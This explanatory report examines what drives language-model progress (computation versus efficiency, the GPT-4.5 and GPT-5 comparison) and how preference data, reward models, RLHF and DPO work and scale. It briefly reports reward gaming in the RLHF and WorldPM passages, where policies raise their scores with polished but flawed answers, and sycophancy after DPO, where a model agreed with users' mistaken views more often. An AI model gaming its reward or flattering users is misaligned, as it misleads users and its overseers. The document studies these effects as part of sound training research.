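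Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(FLOP) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Log-odds account for the 100% limit on scores, so ten times the computation takes a model from 50% to about 69%, but from 90% only to about 95%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's own methods and data, and the remainder is what is particular to one model.

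Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent increase in computation. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised the log-odds by 0.69. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the computation to reach the same score.

Across all 809 models, computation explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half is specific to individual models. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to computation. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models in the study's first and last periods, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself predicts a gain of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while effects specific to the two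 models subtracted 1.3.

This result depends on how much computation GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used a third-party website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. An online commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a study of training efficiency, estimates about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, one twentieth as much. The result also depends on the slope, which fell from 0.79 to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues fitted only the 61 largest models from major developers. The next table applies both slopes to both estimates.

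| Computation used for GPT-4.5 | Gain predicted by a slope of 0.79 | Gain predicted by a slope of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The actual gain was 2.5, so scale could account for all of it or for less than half. The lowest figure is probably too low, because the slope of 0.47 comes from a fit to the high estimates. If the largest models used less computation than those estimates, the fitted slope would be steeper. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, and computation was still the main source of frontier progress.

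The 5,000-fold increase also depends on the starting point. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, a smaller and weaker model than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Part of the increase is therefore the gap between an open model of moderate size and the largest closed one. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because there was no data on how much computation these steps use. Adding the ten reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues had excluded lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though scale remained the largest factor.

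Methods and data matter more for small models. Among major developers, the computation needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

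### How fast efficiency improves

Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, because developers stop using a test once most models do well on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a sets how steeply the score rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50% on it. If two models share no test, other models that took both sets of tests connect them. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

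On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Progress seems to have sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, although the same method also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. Progress is also fast when measured by the length of software and research tasks that models complete half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which this length has doubled every four to seven months for the leading models.

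To separate efficiency from scale, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training computation, k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to capability. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model. Among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, and

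e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

With no growth in training computation, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 a year, just over half of the actual 0.55. Scale would then account for a little less than half of the gain, far below the 80% to 90% that Mertens and colleagues found. But Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 a year for the gain at fixed computation, so scale's share could be anywhere from about a tenth to four fifths. Most of this uncertainty comes from k. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold efficiency gain each year, while using Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

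The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, published a faster estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses a series of score levels on an index that combines ten tests. For each level, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation. The slope is the yearly efficiency gain. The median slope was 16-fold and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The paper's overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

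A critic objected that the result came mainly from models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted average fell only to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material close to the tests and to use extra computation when answering.

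| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | shared progress, 2022 to 2025 | 3- to 4-fold (calculated from 7.5 in total) | not given per year |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models up to GPT-5 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | catching up with an earlier model, 2023 to 2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 200 for the overall estimate |

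The first row comes from an earlier paper led by the same researcher, as summarised in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The Epoch AI article compares the published estimates and gives a guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. In October 2026, Tadepalli still found that estimates differed by a factor of ten.

### Why the estimates disagree

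The MIRI study measures how quickly developers can match an existing model with less computation. This can be much easier than surpassing the best model so far, because developers already know the result is possible and can use the existing model to generate training data for a smaller one. In distillation, a small model is trained on a large model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the large model's performance and took about 3% as much computation to train. Studies usually count only the small model's training, so the benefit of the computation spent on the large model looks like an efficiency gain. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, but companies do not always reveal how they trained a model.

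Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from a better training method. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design could explain such a difference, and thinks much of it comes from cleaner training data and machine-written data. This supports Rogers and Luccioni's view that developers improve models partly by supplying more knowledge.

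Another problem is that developers with better methods may also use more computation than others in the same year. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that if they do, a regression attributes some of their skill to scale and understates efficiency gains. If they use less computation, it overstates those gains. Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by including a term for each developer. But a company's newest model is often both its largest and the one with its best methods, and a fixed term for the company can't separate the effects of scale and methods.

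The most serious difficulty is that efficiency gains can themselves depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, in logarithmic terms, to two changes whose benefits grow with computation: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. Once the transformer existed, developers could have measured rising efficiency relative to an LSTM just by building larger transformers, though the same models might show almost no gain relative to an early transformer. Some of the progress that other studies attribute to better methods may therefore be due to scale.

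Most estimates ignore the possibility that the value of an efficiency gain may vary with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a tenfold increase in computation to be worth about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumes that a tenfold efficiency gain is worth the same at any scale. It calls for measurements at several scales to test this assumption. Gundlach and colleagues made such measurements, but only with very small models.

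### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 seems to contradict the scaling hypothesis. It did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests, although OpenAI very likely used less computation to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. At the average value of k, that should add 0.39 to its capability on Ho and colleagues' scale. The actual gain was 0.49, so the extra computation could explain about four fifths of it. GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 without any increase in training computation. To get the same gain from more computation alone, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much as GPT-4.5 used.

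Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training computation. Tripling computation adds about 0.18 on this scale, and o3 scored 0.91 above GPT-4. Larger training runs could therefore explain only about a fifth of the difference. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the largest models of the time, used more than three times GPT-4's computation but did not clearly beat its competitors.

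Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort to post-training. Developers had been using about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made extra post-training much more useful. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it would get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate and varies with the test.

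OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because experiments on a large model are slow and expensive and there was not enough suitable training material. Competitors were also pressing OpenAI to release a new model soon. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, but its account fits the timing and the public cost estimates.

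The comparison leaves out several uses of computation. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total computation to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's capability score also comes from a setting in which the model writes long intermediate steps, which takes more computation each time someone uses it. And if a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, part of the computation used to train that model arguably belongs in the total.

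GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a better model does not need a larger pre-training run. It is weaker evidence against the scaling hypothesis as a whole, because developers may have found that computation is more useful outside pre-training.

### Why smooth loss can give uneven scores

Tests can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right. If the tokens are equally hard and errors are independent, the expected score is the probability of getting a single token right, raised to the tenth power.

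| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |

The loss falls steadily from the first row to the last, but the score stays near zero for much of the way and then climbs quickly. Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 25% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the model still chooses the wrong one and its score does not change.

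Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. One of their Mamba models never did better than random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Yet its loss on the correct answers fell smoothly as its loss on general text fell, an improvement that accuracy alone would have missed.

Rogers and Luccioni describe a dispute over claims that certain abilities are absent in small models and appear abruptly in large ones. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers, and produced similar jumps in a simple network that was not a language model. Wei replied that strict scores are the ones that matter in practice, since a user needs the whole answer to be right. He also argued that some abilities are far harder to predict than others. Researchers can predict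 a large model's performance on some problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but on others they can't do so even from models trained with half.

Rogers and Luccioni are not convinced by the comparison, because the developers of GPT-4, the well-predicted case, chose the test in advance and worked to make the model's performance on it predictable, while nobody had done this for the tests that were poorly predicted. They also note that companies often release models in only a few sizes, such as 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, so a score that appears to jump between two sizes might rise smoothly if there were models in between.

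A model's score can jump without a sudden change inside the model, but developers can't tell from a smooth loss curve when the model will become useful for a particular task. Larger models also don't improve at everything. Rogers and Luccioni cite the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition that found tasks, including some in logical reasoning, on which performance did not seem to improve with size.

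### Has scaling stopped working?

After GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, some commentators concluded that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that this seemed plausible because each main GPT model had used roughly 100 times the computation of the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern. The article also quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI was disappointed because GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model.

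tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* disagrees. It fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months, and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the prediction. On this view, pre-training still works as before, but developers have found cheaper ways to improve their models.

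The result is evidence against the claim that larger pre-training runs have stopped helping. But the prediction covers only the effect of computation, and OpenAI also had about two years between the two models to improve its methods. If efficiency had improved as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, GPT-4.5 should have been well above the trend. It only matched the trend, which may mean that scale worked as expected and OpenAI gained little from better methods, or that better methods made up for a weaker effect of scale.

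People who accept that scale improves models still disagree about how long scaling can continue. Mertens and colleagues think frontier progress may slow significantly if computation stops growing at its past rate, because developers would then have to rely on better methods. Rogers and Luccioni think scaling is limited by the knowledge people can supply as training data. An Epoch AI author notes that models kept improving through a year in which training computation grew little, and considers better data the more likely reason.

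Epoch AI expected the shift away from larger training runs to be temporary. In September 2025 it estimated that post-training computation could grow tenfold every four months, but that developers could sustain this pace for little more than a year. After that, post-training would cost so much that further progress would require a larger total training budget, so GPT-6 would probably need more computation than GPT-4.5. This prediction is hard to check because OpenAI has not published the training computation of its later models.

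## What is preference data, and how much of it is used?

Preference data consists of judgements about which response to a prompt is better. Post-training relies partly on this data, and OpenAI seems to have moved much of its effort to post-training.

### From a prompt to a label

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preference data for InstructGPT. Most prompts came from customers who had typed them into a test page on OpenAI's website. The team removed personal information and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. One sample prompt was a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. For each prompt, OpenAI's models wrote four to nine responses, and a contractor ranked them.

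Suppose the contractor ranks response A, which gives five different ideas, above response B, which gives one idea in five wordings. The preference pair records that A is better, but not why. Ranking four responses gives six such pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

Meta used a slightly different procedure for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote the prompts themselves and chose between two responses from different versions of the model. They also rated the chosen response significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better.

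### How a reward model learns from pairs

To train on these choices, developers usually assume that every response has a hidden reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns rewards into probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change these percentages.

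The formula puts all responses on a single scale, so if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the predicted rate for preferring A to C is 88%. A group of people with different tastes may not follow this pattern.

Annotators also disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At that rate, if two people choose independently according to the formula, each picks the higher-reward response at most about 84% of the time, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Even a perfect reward model would then mispredict at least about one label in six.

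A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces one number instead of a probability for every token. Its loss on a pair is

−ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l))]

where w is the response the annotator chose and l is the one the annotator rejected. As in pre-training, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.31 if the chosen one scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the other.

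Repeating preference data seems to help less than repeating text. Meta trained its reward models for only one pass over the data because longer training could make them overfit. OpenAI found that even one pass caused overfitting when it shuffled the pairs from each ranking into the dataset as separate examples, because the same response then appeared in several of them. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together solved the problem.

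Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before scoring. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The reasoning takes more computation, so *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a penalty for long reasoning when training such a model.

### Two ways to use the data

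In RLHF, the policy writes responses to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability the policy gives to a response and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. A response that has become three times as likely incurs a penalty of 1.1β. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses the annotators compared, where the reward model is most accurate, and stops it from always giving a single high-scoring answer. A policy's score can still rise without its responses improving, which is known as overoptimisation.

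Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the exact solution to the RLHF objective:

π = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, and it is very expensive to estimate. Solving for the reward gives

r = β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference. The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is therefore

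−ln [1 / (1 + e^−d)], where d = β ln(π_w/π₀_w) − β ln(π_l/π₀_l)

The developer can minimise this directly on the preference pairs, without having the policy generate anything during training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses a β of 0.1. To reach a difference of 1, the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one must increase about 22,000-fold. Small changes to each token can produce this increase, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a 500-token response, raising each token's probability by about 2% is enough.

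Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. DPO has since become common among open models. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models trained with it.

One weakness of a fixed set of pairs is that it often contains responses by other models, which may differ from what the policy would write. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a second round of DPO that keeps the prompts, discards the old responses and trains on new ones.

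### Who supplies the labels, and at what cost

Paid annotators judge how well a response follows the developer's guidelines. OpenAI selected its contractors with a screening test and told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The contractors judged responses to prompts that other people had written, so they sometimes had to guess what the user wanted. Meta excluded every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

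The main expense is paying annotators for their time. Two responses of 500 tokens each total roughly 750 words, or about three minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. At that rate, a million pairs would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is $1 million. For comparison, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Olmo 3* that the chips for training a model with 32 billion parameters cost $2.75 million. Careful labelling takes longer than reading alone. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, had to use a search engine for tasks involving facts and a language model to run any code.

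Comparison sites get preference data from unpaid users, though they have to pay to run the models. On Chatbot Arena, a user talks to two models at once and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users in roughly the first nine months. The site was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. At that rate, collecting a million votes would take 500 to 1,000 days. The votes measure what volunteers like in answers to their own questions. 77% of the conversations were in English. NVIDIA used some of the site's data to train the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

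Forum votes are even cheaper to collect because they already exist. Wang and colleagues took two answers to the same post and treated the one with more net upvotes as better. But the voters weren't asked to compare those two answers, and the answers were written by forum users rather than by the model the developer wants to improve.

A language model can also judge which response is better. For Jais 2, a leading model chose the better response in each pair. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge for part of their data. For another part, they had a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion answer the same prompt, and assumed without a judge that the larger model's answer was better. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses the same two models to make its pairs.

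Labels of this kind require only computation, though *Skywork-Reward-V2* warns that even automatic labelling can be prohibitively expensive for tens of millions of pairs. The labels may also reflect length rather than quality, because judge models tend to prefer longer answers and larger models tend to write them. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found another side effect: after DPO, its 7-billion-parameter model went along with users' mistaken views more than twice as often. This rate was higher after training only on the pairs without a judge than after training only on those judged by GPT-4.1.

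Many developers mix sources of preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combines human-labelled pairs with pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad response and a weaker model wrote the good one. NVIDIA got the stronger model to answer badly by, for example, giving it a slightly off-topic prompt, because ordinary bad answers would be too easy for a reward model to detect.

### Disclosed sizes

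Published dataset sizes are hard to compare because they use different units. UltraFeedback, a widely used public set, has four responses to each prompt and 256,000 responses in total, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026). That makes about 64,000 prompts and up to 384,000 pairs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) uses a version with 61,135 pairs for DPO. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts could give from 198,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

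| Set | Size | Unit | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | 33,000 | prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses | contractors |
| *Llama 2* (2023) | 1,418,091 | pairs | annotators |
| *Chatbot Arena* (to January 2024) | 240,000 | votes | site users |
| WorldPM, Wang and colleagues (2025) | 15 million | pairs | forum votes |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) | 82,000 | pairs | annotators and models |
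| Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues (2025) | 200,000 | prompts | models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues (2025) | 259,922 | pairs | models |
| *EngGPT2* (2026) | about 1 billion | tokens | models |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) | over 100,000 | pairs | reward model and annotators |
| *Jais 2* (2026) | over 200,000 | pairs | judge model |
| *Apertus 1.5* (2026) | 245,898 | pairs | models |

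The preference datasets for open models in 2026 are no larger than the one Meta collected in 2023, and several are much smaller. They also overlap, as the pairs for Apertus 1.5 are a filtered subset of those for Olmo 3 Instruct. The datasets with more than 10 million pairs (WorldPM and the 26 million pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*) consist mostly of reused votes or public datasets rather than new annotation.

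The table has no current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI published the number of ranked prompts and contractors for InstructGPT, but a year later it did not disclose the size of GPT-4's datasets. The table therefore can't show whether the leading companies use far more labels than open developers, what they pay for them, or how many come from people.

### Preference data against pre-training text

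One million preference pairs contain about one billion tokens if each response is 500 tokens long. A pre-training corpus of 35 trillion tokens is 35,000 times as large. The assumed length is realistic, since comparisons in Meta's Llama 2 preference data average about 1,030 tokens, counting the conversation shared by both responses once. At that average, Meta's whole set has about 1.5 billion tokens.

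The gap is even wider when counted in labels, because every token of pre-training text serves as a label, while a preference pair has only one. That label carries at most one bit, so a million labels carry at most 125 kilobytes.

But preference labels serve a different purpose from pre-training text. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants a language model to contain information about the misconception, but not to repeat it in half of its answers. Pre-training supplies the knowledge, and the labels help select among the answers the model can already write, which may take far less data.

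Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of public language tasks. They compared it with InstructGPT, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers and 33,000 with ranked responses. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's response 78% of the time. InstructGPT had an advantage, because its training prompts resembled the test prompts and FLAN has few open-ended writing tasks. Even so, the result shows that the number of examples is a poor guide to their value.

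In RLHF, each label can also affect many more responses than the two in its pair, because the reward model can score any number of new responses. OpenAI ran its reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

Some labels are also more informative than others. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 81% of the choices that annotators had marked as significantly better, but only 55% of those marked as negligibly better, which is little more than chance. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tested whether choosing pairs carefully makes a small number of labels more useful. It selected 175 comparisons from a pool of 1,000 prompts and used them to train a version of GPT-2 to write film reviews. At a given KL divergence, the model received a higher reward than one trained on the first 175 comparisons in the pool.

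A label can become less useful as the policy changes, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons every week, using its latest models. It also kept the older public datasets because they did not seem to do any harm.

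## Do reward models improve with more preference data?

A reward model is useful if it can predict which of two new responses a person will prefer. Researchers measure this by accuracy on held-out pairs, where guessing scores 50%, or by the Bradley–Terry loss, where guessing gives 0.69. In most published experiments, both measures improve with more training pairs, but the gains are small, and on some tests there are none.

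### The first curves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points. The experiment covered only three doublings of the data, so it is weak evidence about the effect of training on millions of comparisons.

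Anthropic ran a similar experiment on conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used about 140,000 comparisons and seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. Each model saw every comparison once at a constant learning rate, so its accuracy partway through training roughly matches what it would have reached with a smaller dataset. The trends were more regular when a model was trained only on helpfulness or only on harmlessness. On OpenAI's summary data, Bai and colleagues found a more complicated pattern.

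### Fifteen million forum votes

Larger experiments need cheaper labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied an extra stage of preference training on forum data, done first so that the reward model needs fewer labels from annotators. They did not measure how the benefit changes with the amount of forum data.

Wang and colleagues studied this question in WorldPM. They gathered about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, counting the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra vote. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and measured the loss on 12 tests from other sources.

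| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 tests) | falls | falls | falls |
| Correct answers (6 tests) | no improvement on any test | falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | falls on all six |
| Subjective preference (3 tests) | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

In the tests with planted flaws, the worse response either contains an inserted factual error or is well written but off topic or incomplete. The loss on these tests fell as a power law in the amount of preference data at every model size, which is the clearest evidence that more preference data helps. This matters in practice because a policy can raise its score by producing polished answers with such flaws.

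The tests with correct answers cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. A developer who tried only the 7-billion-parameter model would have concluded that more data made it worse at judging answers to difficult science questions. Wang and colleagues call the improvement in the largest model emergent. But they tested only three model sizes, with a tenfold gap between the two largest, so their results can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Rogers and Luccioni made the same objection to claims about emergent abilities in language models.

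Gains can look larger in loss curves than in accuracy. In side experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, going from 800,000 to 2 million Stack Exchange pairs raised average accuracy on five groups of tests from 71.7% to 72.4%, though accuracy fell on one group. The average gain is about half a percentage point per doubling of the data, less than half the rate OpenAI found for summaries.

The kind of forum question seemed to matter little. Training on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics section alone gave nearly the same results as training on pairs from the whole site. The vote margin didn't matter much either, since pairs separated by one or two votes were about as useful as pairs separated by more than ten.

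The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. At the same moment its gradients, which set the direction and size of each parameter update, spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. But it happened in a single run, and a quirk in the data or the optimiser could produce a similar spike. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would be a simple check.

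### Why more votes did not help on subjective tests

The three subjective tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and judgements by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding their reward model's progress on these tests. People and language models often favour longer answers with more formatting, but the reward model relied less on such features as it trained.

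This change was visible in held-out forum pairs. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose steadily. The model had first learned to favor longer answers, and then learned when shorter ones were better. On a test whose judges favor longer answers regardless of quality, learning this can lower the score.

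To correct for style, they fitted a formula that predicts each test label from the differences between the two responses in reward model score and in length, lists, headings and bold text. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the Chatbot Arena votes and the trained annotators' ratings, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's judgements. Model size therefore did help with subjective preferences, but more training data still did not.

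Style can't be the whole explanation, because the curve for the trained annotators' ratings was also flat, and the correction hardly changed those results. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that forum voters and the test judges also differ in other ways.

Overconfidence can also raise the loss without making the model's choices worse. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and its two scores always differ by 1.4. Its loss is then 0.50. If the difference grows to 3 and every ranking stays the same, the loss rises to 0.65, because the model is much more confident about its mistakes. But the curves stayed flat even after the style correction, which also rescales the scores and so removes most of this effect.

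Some of the test labels are wrong. One Chatbot Arena question asks whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The answer is no, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter chose an answer with a false proof over one that gave this counterexample. WorldPM scored the correct answer higher, which counts as an error on the test.

### Forum votes before ordinary preference data

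Training on forum votes may help a model learn from other labels, even where it doesn't improve a test score directly. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the same language model without training on forum votes. The table gives style-corrected accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model. The figures for correct answers are averages over five tests.

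| Dataset | Pairs | Correct answers, without forum votes | Correct answers, with | Chatbot Arena votes, without forum votes | Chatbot Arena votes, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.5% | 70.8% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 68.0% | 71.6% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 73.5% | 74.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The forum votes helped in every row, but their benefit on correct answers shrank from 5.3 points with the smallest dataset to 1.3 with the largest. Training on RLHFlow alone also worked better than training on 15 million forum pairs and then HelpSteer2. A forum pair is therefore worth far less than an ordinary one, although RLHFlow and HelpSteer2 differ in content as well as size. The 72-billion-parameter model showed no consistent gain from the forum votes on safety tests.

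### Learning to tell models apart

Another way around the shortage of labels is to pre-train the reward model on a task that needs none. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called POLAR, which pre-trains the reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. One language model continues a passage twice and another continues it once. Given one of the first model's continuations as a reference, the reward model learns to score that model's other continuation higher than the second model's.

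Dou and colleagues generated 3.6 trillion tokens this way, using 184 language models and checkpoints saved during training. They introduced human preferences only afterwards, training the reward model on people's rankings of three responses to each prompt. The finished model compares a response with a reference answer of the kind the developer wants.

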